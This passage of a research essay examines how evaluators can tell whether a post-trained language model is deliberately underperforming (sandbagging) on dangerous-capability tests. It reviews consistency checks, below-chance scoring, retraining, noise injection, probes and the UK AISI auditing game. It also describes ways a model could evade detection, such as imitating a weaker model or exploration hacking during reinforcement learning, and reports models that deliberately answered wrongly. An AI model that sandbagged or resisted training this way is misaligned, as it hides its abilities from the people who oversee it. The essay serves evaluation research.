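Suppose a model leaves out half of what it knows about a virus because the full answer seems harmful, and presents the rest as complete. The omission serves a purpose, so it could count as the strategic underperformance that van der Weij and colleagues describe in *AI Sandbagging*. It also fits the description of sandbagging in Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't* as intentionally downplaying or denying one's capabilities. Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave, seems to take the same view. The passage that Forethought quotes tells Claude to help as well as it can or make any shortfall clear, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response".

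Other researchers use "sandbagging" more narrowly. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* focuses on sandbagging by misaligned models, whose goals conflict with those of their developers. *Propensities Please* (2026) counts a question as sandbagged only if the model gives a wrong answer and an AI judge finds that the error was deliberate. It excludes attempts with no answer, and an accurate answer that lacks detail wouldn't count. UK AISI likewise kept soft refusals separate from sandbagging.

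The disagreement is partly about whether a trained reluctance counts as a strategy. The model may have learned that conversations with unpleasant people contain shorter answers, without ever deciding to hold back. Even if it does decide to hold back, it may be doing so to avoid helping people cause harm, which is the aim its developers gave it.

An evaluator who uses the broad definition will find sandbagging often, mostly in models that are only being cautious. Such findings would be weak evidence that a model is deceiving its developers, and people might start to ignore them. An evaluator who uses the narrow definition may attribute a low score to normal safety behaviour and overlook a dangerous ability that a user could still draw out with a more innocent-sounding prompt. The evaluator could also miss a model that really was hiding its abilities, if it gave thin answers on dangerous subjects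 as a cautious model would.

Under either definition, the evaluator still has to recover what the model left out. Whether to trust the model depends more on who it is withholding information from. A model that gives less detail to a self-declared thief may be following its training. It is much harder to excuse a model that gives less detail to an authorised tester after being told that a full answer is safe and wanted, and still claims it has left nothing out.

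## Can the pattern of answers distinguish hiding from inability?

A total score leaves out most of the information in a model's answers. Two post-trained models could both score 45% on the virology test while missing different questions. An evaluator can study those mistakes without retraining the models or looking inside them. But the patterns that look most suspicious usually have ordinary causes too.

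| Pattern | Sandbagging | Lost ability | Format mismatch | Refusals and thinner answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap on dangerous questions but not on similar harmless ones | Yes, if selective | Sometimes, because forgetting is uneven | Unlikely if the layout is the same | Yes |
| Lower score when a high score seems costly | Yes, if the model believes it | No | Only if the added text disrupts the format | Yes, if the added text sounds dangerous |
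| Easy questions wrong, hard ones right | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Different answers when the wording changes | Often | Yes, if the model is unsure | Yes | Yes |
| Fewer correct answers than guessing would give | Sometimes | Rarely | Only through a marking error | Mainly if refusals count as wrong |

Ordinary refusal training can produce all five patterns. An evaluator can largely rule out this cause only for the last pattern, by counting just the questions the model answered.

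### Similar questions without the danger

The evaluator could write a second set of questions about plant viruses, with the same format and kind of reasoning, chosen so that the base model scores 62%, as it did on the virology test. Suppose the post-trained model scores 58% on this set. Post-training then lowered the score by 4 points on harmless questions and 17 on dangerous ones. Format problems and general damage should lower both scores by similar amounts, so they are poor explanations for the 13-point difference.

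Sandbagging would explain a drop on hazardous questions but not harmless ones, but so would refusals. Forgetting might too, because post-training doesn't affect all knowledge equally. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared nearly 30 models before and after further training. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting overall, highest in cultural and general knowledge, while many mathematics answers improved. Mathematics questions would therefore be a bad control for a test of virology facts. The harmless questions need to test facts about as obscure as the hazardous ones, or ordinary forgetting will look like a selective drop.

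A developer may also have tried to make the model forget dangerous facts. Taylor and colleagues point out that a shallow attempt to do this could accidentally train the model to underperform covertly. Training that removes a model's open refusals but not its reluctance to help could have the same effect.

The test also needs many questions. With 200 in each set, the standard error of the excess, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, could be as high as 7 points. An excess of 13 points would then be suggestive at most. Finding no excess doesn't rule out sandbagging, since the model may be holding back on everything.

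### Changing the stakes

Another approach keeps the questions the same and changes what the model believes about the test. *Propensities Please* gives models a harmless task under two conditions. One prompt contains only the task. The other adds a note that presents the task as part of the "Research Sabotage Assessment Battery", an invented dangerous-capability evaluation, and warns that models scoring above a ceiling will have the capability removed. The researchers also fine-tune the model on made-up documents that support this claim.

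The model has little reason to refuse a harmless task. A lower score with the note would show that the model is willing to sandbag, but not that it did so on any real test. To investigate the 17-point gap, an evaluator would have to add notes to the virology questions themselves, where mentioning dangerous capabilities might also make a cautious model say less.

Two more notes would help separate the explanations. One would be equally long but say nothing about consequences. The other would reverse the incentive by saying that a *low* score leads to retraining. A model that has lost the ability should score about the same with every note. If extra text disrupts the format, all the notes should lower the score. A cautious model should do worse whenever the note mentions danger, whether the penalty is for a high score or a low one. A model that sandbags to avoid restrictions should do worse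 only when the note says a high score will lead to them.

A model that adjusts its answers to what the tester seems to prefer could also produce that last pattern, as o3 sometimes seemed to do in Apollo and OpenAI's tests. Testers should give the base model the notes too, since it might produce poor answers only because they are a plausible way to continue a document about a feared test.

If the score doesn't change, the model may still be sandbagging. It may not believe the notes, or it may recognise virology questions as a dangerous-capability test without being told.

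### Easy failures and hard successes

A model that gets graduate-level questions right and school-level ones wrong appears to be making mistakes on purpose. Van der Weij and colleagues proposed plotting accuracy against difficulty to check for this. The invented scores below, in percent, show why the check is less conclusive than it sounds. Each third of the virology test has 100 questions.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall |
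|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 90 | 60 | 36 | 62 |
| Post-trained, with less ability | 70 | 38 | 27 | 45 |
| Post-trained, spoiling correct answers at random | 65 | 44 | 26 | 45 |
| Post-trained, mostly spoiling easy answers | 50 | 49 | 36 | 45 |

The last model stands out because it matches its base on hard questions but scores 40 points lower on easy ones. The model that spoils 27% of its correct answers at random is hard to distinguish from the honestly weaker model. Their scores differ by no more than 6 points in any group, and with 100 questions per group, the standard error of a single score is about 5 points.

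Real abilities are also uneven. In one of Taylor and colleagues' tests, the small Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 97% at tic-tac-toe, surprisingly high compared with much larger models. Refusals can make the pattern of scores even more unusual, because a model may refuse an easy question that names a pathogen and its effects openly but answer a hard one that describes them in technical language.

Psychologists use a cleverer version of this check to detect faked memory loss. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* describes one example, the Test of Memory Malingering. Examiners show a person 50 line drawings, then pair each drawing with a new one and ask which the person saw before. Fakers believe that an impaired person couldn't do this, but impaired people can. Examiners therefore suspect faking at a score of 45 or below, although guessing would give about 25.

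The equivalent for a language model would be a set of questions that seem to require expertise but that even weak models answer correctly. A sandbagging model that misjudged what weak models know would get more of them wrong than a weak model does. The evaluator would first have to test the questions on several honest models, including some with refusal training.

### Asking the same question in different words

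Someone who pretends not to know an answer has to make up a wrong one, and may make up a different one when the question is reworded. *Same Question, Different Lies* (Lin, Bernabeu-Perez et al., 2026) uses this idea to detect sandbagging. Its method, Cross-Context Consistency (C³), gives the model several paraphrases of a question, converts each answer into an embedding (a list of numbers representing the text's meaning), and averages the distances between the embeddings. A large average distance counts as a sign of sandbagging.

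The method needs neither training examples of sandbagging nor access to the model's weights. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, the same researchers report that cross-context consistency caught 67% of sandbagging while wrongly flagging 5% of honest behaviour, but they still regard the problem as open.

C³ assumes that a model lacking an ability makes the same mistakes each time. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) provides evidence against this. It tested 16 models that had not been instructed to sandbag, and put an irrelevant sentence before each question, such as a remark about tourists at a castle before a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace. Wrong answers tended to change more than right ones.

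A model that doesn't know an answer often guesses, and its guesses vary. On simple arithmetic problems, a randomly chosen right answer was more stable than a randomly chosen wrong one about 92% of the time. On high-school statistics problems, this was true only about 60% of the time, and 50% would mean that stability was unrelated to correctness.

The two findings are compatible if pretended mistakes vary even more than honest ones. But variation in a post-trained model's wrong answers isn't suspicious just because its base model's right answers vary less. It would be fairer to compare those wrong answers with the same model's wrong answers to harmless questions of similar difficulty. Refusal training complicates even this comparison, because the model may give a less detailed answer when one wording sounds more dangerous than another.

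*When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* also describes two failures that matter for comparisons with a base model. A detector trained on the embeddings of honest and deceptive text caught 89% of sandbagging when the honest and sandbagging answers came from different models, but 2% when they came from the same model, because it had learned to identify which model wrote the text. Base and post-trained models write very differently, so a detector trained on their answers could easily fail in the same way. A separate monitor, which rated answers for suspicion, tended to give wrong answers higher ratings whether or not they were deliberate. A post-trained model that scores below its base model gives more wrong answers, so such a monitor would be likely to rate any gap as suspicious.

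### Scoring worse than a guesser

Consistently wrong answers are much harder to produce through ignorance. Tsuji (2023), in *Effectiveness of the forced-choice coin test for detecting malingering*, describes a theft suspect who was pretending to have an intellectual disability. Tsuji showed him two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more. The suspect chose the wrong set every time in more than ten trials. Someone who couldn't tell would have a (1/2)^10, or about 0.1%, chance of being wrong ten times in a row, so the suspect must have known the answer.

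The same reasoning works for multiple-choice exams. On 100 questions with four options each, a guesser expects 25 correct answers. The standard deviation is

√(100 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 4.3,

so 10 correct answers is about 3.5 standard deviations too low. The exact probability that a guesser gets 10 or fewer is about 1 in 7,300. A model with that score probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them.

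The evaluator first has to rule out ordinary causes of a below-chance score. A model that refused 60 questions and guessed the other 40 would also average 10 correct answers, so the evaluator should count only questions that received a valid answer. *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, which applies the method to hearing tests, warns that technical or procedural errors can also push a score below chance. For example, a marking program could read every B as a C. Questions built around popular myths could also lower the score, because a model that had learned the myths would reliably answer wrong. If the base model answers the same questions correctly under the same marking, marking errors and learned myths both become less likely explanations.

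Even a genuine below-chance score doesn't show why the model avoided the correct answers. A model with safety training might knowingly pick a wrong option to avoid giving dangerous information, without any wish to escape restrictions.

The test also misses most ways of underperforming. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that a substantial proportion of people who fake an impairment deliberately randomise their answers, and so score at chance. A language model could do the same, or deliberately get only some answers wrong. The post-trained model in the virology example scores 45%, well above the 25% expected by chance, so the test would not flag it even if it lost all 17 points on purpose.

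### Small models that favoured a letter

*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, April 2026) tested whether language models that are told to fail behave like Tsuji's suspect. Cacioli gave three small instruction-tuned models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, 500 questions in each of four MMLU-Pro subjects. The questions have ten options, so guessing gives 10% accuracy. The models had to reply with a single letter.

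When Cacioli told the models to underperform, none of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below 10%. The lowest score was 15.6%, by Llama on law. Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction and gave their usual answer to between 61% and 89% of the questions, depending on the subject. Llama followed it by favouring two letters, choosing E 31.8% of the time and F 26.1%. On physics questions where E was correct, Llama scored 32.7 points higher than when it wasn't told to underperform.

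The models' failure to score below chance wasn't always due to a lack of ability. When Cacioli told them to pick the least likely answer, Qwen's score on economics fell to 2.4% and Phi's to 3.0%. These two models could avoid correct answers, but didn't when told only to "underperform". Llama stayed above 10% even with the more explicit instruction.

*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, a follow-up by Cacioli from the same month, tested whether Llama's preference for E came from the way MMLU-Pro arranges its options. Cacioli rotated the ten options by one to nine places. Llama chose E 51.2% of the time before the change and 49.9% after it. After the rotation, it was right on 72.1% of questions when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A, compared with 38.0% overall when it answered honestly.

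However, the planned test gave an ambiguous result. Cacioli had decided in advance that Llama would count as following position if it kept the same letter on more than half the questions after the options moved, and it did so on 37.3%. Llama seems to have favoured E and nearby letters without following a fixed rule. The strength of this preference also differed between the two studies, although they used the same model and questions.

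A sudden preference for certain letters might still be an easy-to-check warning sign. When Llama was answering honestly, moving the options changed its accuracy by only 0.2 points. But a format problem can also produce such a preference, as when a sample layout led Llama2-70b-Chat to favour C. Cacioli acknowledges that the false-positive rate is unknown, and that a more sophisticated model might choose wrong answers by their content and show no preference for any letter.

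Even small models may be capable of that. *White Box Control at UK AISI* reports that researchers were surprised by how subtly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a close relative of Cacioli's model, could sandbag on simple tasks when prompted to.

### Which answers changed after post-training?

Comparing the two models' answers to each question shows which ones the post-trained model has started to get wrong. On a 100-question virology test, a gap of 17 points could mean that 17 answers went from right to wrong and none went from wrong to right. It could also mean that 35 went from right to wrong and 18 from wrong to right. The second pattern looks more like a broad change in the model's answers than a targeted loss.

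Some of these changes are only luck. Harmon and colleagues estimate how many by assuming that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the *k* options, and that its guesses before and after training are independent. The share of questions expected to go from right to wrong by chance is then

(1 − base score) ÷ (*k* − 1) × (1 − post-trained score).

For the virology test, this is 0.38 ÷ 3 × 0.55, or about 7 questions in 100. The estimate for changes from wrong to right is the same, so after correction the second pattern has about 28 losses and 11 gains.

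Many real losses have nothing to do with strategy. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compared eight versions of each model, saved during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. On average, for up to 25% of a test's questions, an earlier version had answered correctly and the final model did not. Many answers switched back and forth between right and wrong during training. Harmon and colleagues read individual answers and found models that replied with a number instead of a letter, or put the answer inside computer code.

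To reduce the noise, an evaluator could ask the base model each question ten times, shuffling the answer options each time, and keep the questions it gets right at least nine times. If the model guessed independently each time, a question would pass this filter about 3 times in 100,000. If the post-trained model fails many of the remaining questions, the evaluator can look for what those questions have in common. Forgetting should mostly affect obscure facts, and format problems should affect questions that share some feature of their layout. Refusal training probably makes a model react partly to alarming words, so it might also cause failures on harmless questions that contain them. A sandbagging model would have more reason to fail questions that matter to the evaluation, even when their wording is mild.

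The filtered questions also make a better below-chance test. Suppose that, before seeing the post-trained model's answers, the evaluator sets aside 100 four-option questions on one dangerous topic that the base model reliably gets right. If post-training had erased everything about the topic, the model should still get about 25 right by guessing. If it gives valid answers to all 100 but gets only 10 right, neither forgetting nor guessing explains the score well.

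### Imitating a weaker model

A model can avoid nearly all of these signs by answering as a weaker model would. It would do worse on harmless questions as well as dangerous ones, miss more hard questions than easy ones, vary its mistakes as an honest model does, and rarely score below chance. In UK AISI's auditing game, Taylor and colleagues trained models to imitate a real weaker model, and these models defeated the tests that relied only on outputs.

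*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) formalises the problem. If a model responds exactly as a weaker model would to every input the evaluator can test, no behavioural test can tell them apart. To detect the imitation, the evaluator needs an input on which the two models' responses visibly differ. Harder questions and better tools help only if they produce such a difference.

A post-trained model that imitated a much weaker model would still score below its base. If it imitated its base instead, the two scores would match, and the evaluator would have no low score to investigate.

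## Can retraining the model or reading its internals settle the matter?

Evaluators who have a model's weights can train the model on correct answers, add random noise to the weights, or examine the model's internal activity while it works. Training has worked well for restoring abilities that researchers had deliberately hidden. But none of these methods has reliably distinguished between a model that hides an ability and an honest model that improves for ordinary reasons.

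### The auditing game

The most thorough trial of these methods is the auditing game that UK AISI ran with FAR.AI and Anthropic and published in December 2025. Taylor and colleagues split into two teams. The red team prepared five models, trained two of them to sandbag, and chose tests of reasoning, coding, science, hacking and tic-tac-toe. It also gave some models odd but harmless habits to make the game harder. The blue team had to identify which models were sandbagging, and on which tests, without knowing how the red team had trained them.

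The blue team stated how confident it was that each model was sandbagging. An answer counted as correct if its stated confidence was at least 90% for a sandbagging model or at most 50% for a harmless one.

| Model | What the red team had made | Confidence without training access | Confidence with training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags only on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
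| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Harmless, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours but could not train the models. It read transcripts, tried many prompts and examined the models' internal activity. Only its answer on Oak was correct, and the team was more confident that Oak was sandbagging on a general reasoning test, where it wasn't, than on the hacking tasks, where it was. The team recommended Cedar as the only model fit for release.

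Prompting misled the team most. It tried sixteen system prompts, including Bible verses, expecting sandbagging models to improve more than honest ones, but some harmless models improved more than Cedar did. Yew's apparent size also misled the team. Yew was a copy of a small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing, but the team expected more from a model that looked so large and found its failures suspicious. An evaluator who assumes that a post-trained model must be at least as able as its base could make the same mistake.

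In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It caught Cedar and cleared Maple but switched to the wrong answer on Oak, finishing with two correct answers out of five. It ran out of time to train Yew, or to train any model on the hacking tasks. Taylor and colleagues later found that this training would probably have corrected the answers on Oak and Yew, though Baobab would still have been hard to clear. One blue team and five models are too few to estimate any method's error rate.

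### The comparison that the rules prevented

The blue team could compare the five models with a small model it knew to be honest. It was not allowed to identify the original models the red team had started from, because it could then have compared each model's scores with its original's. The game therefore excluded the comparison an evaluator makes when measuring a gap.

Another rule barred the harmless models from scoring more than five percentage points below their originals on any test in the game. Taylor and colleagues explain that they could not reliably verify that a model had really lost an ability. A larger drop might have meant that the red team had accidentally taught a supposedly harmless model to underperform in certain circumstances.

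With this limit in place, the blue team could have used the original scores to identify sandbagging models, because only a sandbagging model could have dropped by more than five points. Real post-training has no such limit. Even the red team had trouble staying within the five-point limit. Baobab and Maple each lost about ten points on the hacking tasks after the training that gave them their odd habits, so the red team left those results out of the game.

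A practice round shows that the comparison can be very misleading even when a model does sandbag. One of the round's models, Beren, imitated a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. The table compares Beren's percentage scores with those of the original model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

| Test | Original | Beren | Beren with password | Gap from original | Points the password restored |
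|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks | 56 | 29 | 46 | 27 | 17 |
| ARC-Challenge | 92 | 62 | 75 | 30 | 13 |
| GPQA | 41 | 20 | 32 | 21 | 12 |
| GSM8K | 98 | 81 | 86 | 17 | 5 |
| MMLU | 82 | 58 | 62 | 24 | 4 |

On MMLU, the password restored only 4 of the 24 missing points. Training may have destroyed the rest of the ability, or the password may not have fully unlocked it. On GSM8K, the gap was 17 points, as in the virology example, and the password restored 5 of them. The model was sandbagging, but an evaluator who blamed sandbagging for the whole gap might have been wrong about most of it.

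The original models in the game had already been through instruction training. Even if the blue team had been able to compare scores with them, any gap would not have reflected the difference in format between a raw base model and an assistant, or the other effects of that earlier post-training. A comparison with a true base model includes both, so there are more innocent explanations to rule out.

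### Training on a correct answer

The blue team's most effective method was on-distribution training, in which evaluators train a model on correct worked examples of the task they are testing. For each test, the team trained the suspect model repeatedly on one transcript of a stronger Claude model solving a problem, then kept the version whose test score had risen most.

Training on a single example raised Cedar's scores above those it reached with its password. When Taylor and colleagues tried this on Oak after the game, its hacking score rose by 35 points. Oak's password had raised that score by only 13 points, so the training must have done more than undo the sandbagging.

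Honest models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on GPQA, and the small trusted model gained 10 on general reasoning. Most models reached nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always responded the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves in the example. The blue team could not tell from the size of an improvement whether they had removed sandbagging or helped an honest model do better.

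In the virology example, suppose one worked answer raised the post-trained model's score from 45% to 60%. A single answer can't contain much virology, so the model must already have known most of what it needed. In the earlier equation, its ability *A* would be about 60, which leaves 2 points of lost ability and 15 points of ability that the model had not shown. That would help anyone deciding how dangerous the model is.

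But the example would also have shown the model how to lay out its answers, how long to reason, and that it should answer questions about viruses. Training on it could therefore have corrected a format problem or a trained reluctance as easily as sandbagging. Training the base model on the same example would help show how much of the improvement came from general test practice, but not why the post-trained model had underperformed.

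The team hoped to find a clearer sign by training a model on one task and testing it on others. Training Cedar on a science question raised its hacking score by 17 points, as one might expect if the training had stopped it from sandbagging across tasks. However, the trusted model also improved at one task after training on another. Oak, which sandbagged only on hacking, barely improved at hacking after training on other tasks. An evaluator who trained the virology model on harmless questions to avoid dangerous material could therefore miss selective sandbagging.

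### Training a model not to refuse

Anti-refusal training uses examples of a model complying with harmful requests. It had worked before on some models deliberately built to sandbag, and it seems well suited to a model that withholds dangerous knowledge. In the auditing game, it soon cut the models' refusals almost to zero, but their scores on most tests got worse. Neither sandbagging model recovered, and trying other training settings afterwards didn't help.

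Taylor and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments succeeded because their training examples were often much closer to the tests. If so, the training may have worked by showing the models how to do the task rather than by discouraging refusals.

This weakens the comparison with a helpful-only model. If a model that sandbagged on virology still scored 45% after anti-refusal training, the result would show only that open refusals didn't cause the low score. An evaluator might wrongly conclude that the model had lost the knowledge.

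### Why locked abilities may be easier to recover

Cedar and Oak are password-locked models, which Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. Researchers build one by training a strong model on a weak model's answers to a set of problems, and on good answers to similar problems with a password added to the prompt. They then test how much of the strong model's ability they can recover without the password.

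For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, one good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU took a few hundred, probably because a single letter gives the model much less to learn from. The imaginary virology test is also multiple choice, so training on one example might fail to raise the score even if the model still had the knowledge. Training on several hundred examples would be a stronger check, but it might also teach the model some virology.

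The training examples also have to be good. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from Llama-7B, the models did better than Llama-7B but did not reach their full ability. Redwood Research illustrates the general point with a model trained on chess grandmasters' games. If the model still plays worse than a grandmaster, it was probably below that level all along. If it plays as well as they do, it might have been better before the training, and the test can't show by how much.

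Some locked models are harder to unlock. According to Taylor and colleagues, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) built locked models using circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen material. Fine-tuning could still recover the hidden abilities, but steering, which pushes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction, could not.

Because researchers trained all of these models to underperform, the behaviour may be closer to a reflex than a plan. A model that was protecting a goal might do well only during retraining, then sandbag again on other questions. Taylor and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that real sandbagging would be as easy to remove.

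Such a model might also leave signs of sandbagging in its written reasoning, whereas Cedar could underperform without reasoning about it because training had already determined when and how it would do so. A real sandbagging model could therefore be harder to retrain than Cedar but easier to notice.

Training examples may also need to match the conditions that make the model sandbag. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) trained small models to fail arithmetic word problems only when the prompt contained a note about an external audit. In one early run, they trained such a model on correct answers without the note, and its score with the note fell from 4% to zero. When the training examples included the note, the score rose to 24%. This is weak evidence, because the run used only 25 questions and recovered only part of the ability,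 but it is a reason to be cautious about one-example results. Cedar sandbagged by default, so any ordinary example of a task matched the conditions in which it held back. An evaluator who doesn't know why a model is sandbagging can't be sure that the examples match.

### Hiding an ability or refusing to learn it

Redwood Research distinguishes a model that hides an ability it already has from one that avoids learning an ability its developers want it to gain. A model that hid its virology knowledge would score below its base, but one that deliberately failed to learn virology during post-training might score the same as its base, because neither model ever had the ability.

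Avoiding learning is possible because reinforcement learning depends on the model's own attempts. In a widely used method called GRPO, the model tries each problem several times, and training strengthens the attempts that did better than the group's average. The strength of the push is

(attempt's reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts, and one succeeds and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the successful attempt gets a push of about +2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so no attempt is strengthened. The training run then looks the same whether the model couldn't succeed or failed on purpose.

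Researchers call it exploration hacking when a model strategically changes what it tries during reinforcement learning to influence the result. A model can do this to hide an ability it already has as well as to avoid learning a new one. Redwood Research imagines a model that noticed an unknown security flaw in Linux while reading code in pre-training. If its developers later reward it for breaking into Linux machines, the model can keep the flaw secret by never exploiting it, so the training will never reinforce its use.

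Refusing to learn is harder when the model doesn't know what would succeed. In Redwood's example, a problem has ten plausible approaches, one of which is best. The model can still pick one arbitrarily and use it every time, so neither the model nor its developers find out whether another would have been better.

The model has to be extremely consistent. If training covers 10,000 problems with eight attempts at each, a model that slips once in a thousand attempts produces about 80 successes for training to build on. For the expected number of successes to be below one, the model must slip less than once in 80,000 attempts. This consistency is easiest when successful answers are very different from unsuccessful ones, because the model is then unlikely to produce a successful one by chance.

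In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, even simple reinforcement learning often recovered most of a locked ability, as long as the researchers could recognise good answers. Those models imitated a weaker model and had no strategy for resisting training. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) instead trained reasoning models to follow specific strategies for underperforming on biosecurity and AI research tasks. These models resisted reinforcement learning on those tasks but kept their performance on related ones.

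The same models recovered quickly when researchers trained them on ordinary worked examples. A model's failure to improve after reinforcement learning is therefore only weak evidence that it lacks an ability, while failure after training on good examples is stronger evidence. But good examples are hardest to find for the tasks where evaluators most want them. There may be nobody who can write a good example answer for an open-ended research project, and training a reasoning model on another model's answers can disrupt how it reasons.

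Researchers have also had to create exploration hacking deliberately so far. Jang and colleagues found that current frontier models sometimes reason explicitly about limiting their exploration when they have enough information about their training. The models did so more often when they discovered that information in their environment than when they were given it in the prompt, but they mostly lacked the tendency to act on such reasoning. If a post-trained model scores below its base, the possibility of exploration hacking is a reason to distrust a failed attempt to recover the lost performance by retraining, but it adds little evidence that the model was sandbagging.

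### Adding noise to the weights

Noise injection needs no correct answers, which makes it attractive when nobody can write them. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*. An evaluator follows these steps:

1. Run the test on the unaltered model and record its score, *b*.
2. Add a small random number to each weight, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero.
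3. Run the same test on the altered model.
4. Repeat with steadily larger noise, raising the standard deviation from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001.
5. Repeat the whole process five times with new random numbers, and record the best score that any altered model achieved, *m*.
6. Divide *m* by *b* to get the improvement ratio.

Adding noise to a model that isn't sandbagging should lower its score. A sandbagging model has both the knowledge and some mechanism that stops it from using that knowledge. If the noise happens to break the mechanism first, the score goes up.

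On WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, Mistral-7B had an average ratio of 2.48 when the prompt told it to fail and 1.05 without that instruction. The difference was much smaller for Llama-3-8B, with ratios of 1.18 and 1.07. A password-locked version of Mistral-7B had a ratio of 3.12 without its password and 1.01 with it.

Even honest models usually had ratios slightly above 1, because the best of several hundred altered models will tend to score a little higher by chance. Their highest average was 1.14. In the virology example, a ratio of 1.14 would raise the post-trained model from 45% to 51%, so an improvement of that size would be little evidence of sandbagging. Reaching the base model's 62% would require a ratio of 1.38.

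Tice and colleagues also tested Mistral Large when nobody had told it to fail. While looking for the test, the model came across a developer's note saying that a model that did too well at arithmetic would not be deployed. It then solved two-thirds of 30 school mathematics problems. Two of the versions altered with noise solved all 30, and neither mentioned the note's incentives in its reasoning. The noise therefore revealed an ability that the model had been holding back. But the unaltered model had stated in its written reasoning that it intended to answer wrongly, so an evaluator could have detected the sandbagging by reading the transcripts.

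The method did less well on the auditing game's models. When Taylor and colleagues tried a version of it after the game, the average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 where it was performing well. Noise sometimes improved the sandbagging models even after the researchers had supplied the password. The method would also have been difficult to calibrate, and running a long task hundreds of times takes a lot of compute. Jang and colleagues had more encouraging results, since they could use noise to detect their models that resisted reinforcement learning.

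If adding random noise to the post-trained model raised its virology score from 45% to 60%, and the improvement held up on new questions, the knowledge must have been in the post-trained weights, because noise could not have supplied it. Averaging the model's weights with its base's would not show this, since the averaged model may get the right answers from the base. With either method, the reason for the original low score would still be uncertain.

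### Reading the model's internal activity

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as input. To build a deception probe, researchers record a model's activations on examples they have labeled honest or deceptive. They find a weight for each number so that the weighted sum tends to be high for deceptive examples and low for honest ones. If the sum is also high while the model takes a virology test, the model may be deceiving the evaluator, or it may be doing something else that the deceptive examples had in common.

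The blue team trained its probes by telling each model to play an honest or dishonest character making statements about the world. The probes gave Cedar high scores on many tests, and the scores remained high after the researchers accounted for whether Cedar's answers were right. Later analysis showed that the scores dropped when Cedar received its password. The probe scores were the best evidence against Cedar in the first phase, but the team didn't trust them enough to act.

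There were good reasons to distrust the probes. They also responded to Baobab's double negatives. They gave Maple high scores against the team's small baseline of ordinary conversations, but not against a larger, more varied baseline that researchers used later. On Oak, their scores were no higher when the model was sandbagging. Probes trained on examples of sandbagging, instead of dishonesty in general, were about as useful.

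Taylor and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features that people can try to interpret. In the sandbagging models, some prominent features seemed to be about errors, hedging or refusal. But in the honest original model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the most active feature was about explaining why it could not fulfil an unethical request, even though the model refused nothing on those tests. An evaluator looking for signs of sandbagging would probably have found that feature suspicious too.

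Other probes are meant to detect when a model recognises that it is being tested. Cacioli cites one that Nguyen and colleagues trained on the same Llama model in 2025. Recognising a test is a step towards sandbagging on it, but an honest model can also recognise one, so a positive result wouldn't explain a low score.

A more basic problem is that a probe trained to distinguish a model from an earlier version of itself can learn to detect fine-tuning instead of sandbagging, as Soopal and colleagues found. Their probe perfectly distinguished their sandbagging models from the unmodified model they had started with. But it also flagged 99.0% and 99.5% of the examples from two harmless versions, which they had trained in the same way but without the sandbagging.

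The obvious remedy is to train the probe on a sandbagging model and a harmless twin with otherwise similar training. This worked almost perfectly for one pair, with false alarms on at most 1.5% of the harmless twin's examples. But the same probe failed on all three new pairs, which were trained from different random starting points. Its AUC scores were 0.16, 0.13 and 0.49. AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random sandbagging example above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

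Training on several pairs at once helped only a little. The researchers had decided in advance that a useful probe should pass on at least four of five unseen pairs. Theirs passed on one, or two when they included a wider range of harmless models. Detectors can also fail when someone adapts a model to avoid them. Soopal and colleagues demonstrate this risk, and *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) acknowledges it for its own account of how sandbagging works.

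Their unmodified model was already instruction-tuned, and their fine-tuning took minutes. A raw base model differs far more from its released version. A probe trained to tell these two apart would probably flag almost everything the released model did, whether or not it was sandbagging. To control for this, an evaluator would need another model, known to be honest, with the same base and nearly the same post-training. An evaluator who could establish that a post-trained model was honest would have much less need for the probe.

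## How much should a gap change an evaluator's mind, and what should follow?

None of these tests can show on its own why a post-trained model scored below its base, so an evaluator has to work with probabilities. The calculation needs two numbers. The prior is the probability that the model was sandbagging, as judged before anyone saw the gap. The likelihood ratio compares how often a gap like this appears with and without sandbagging:

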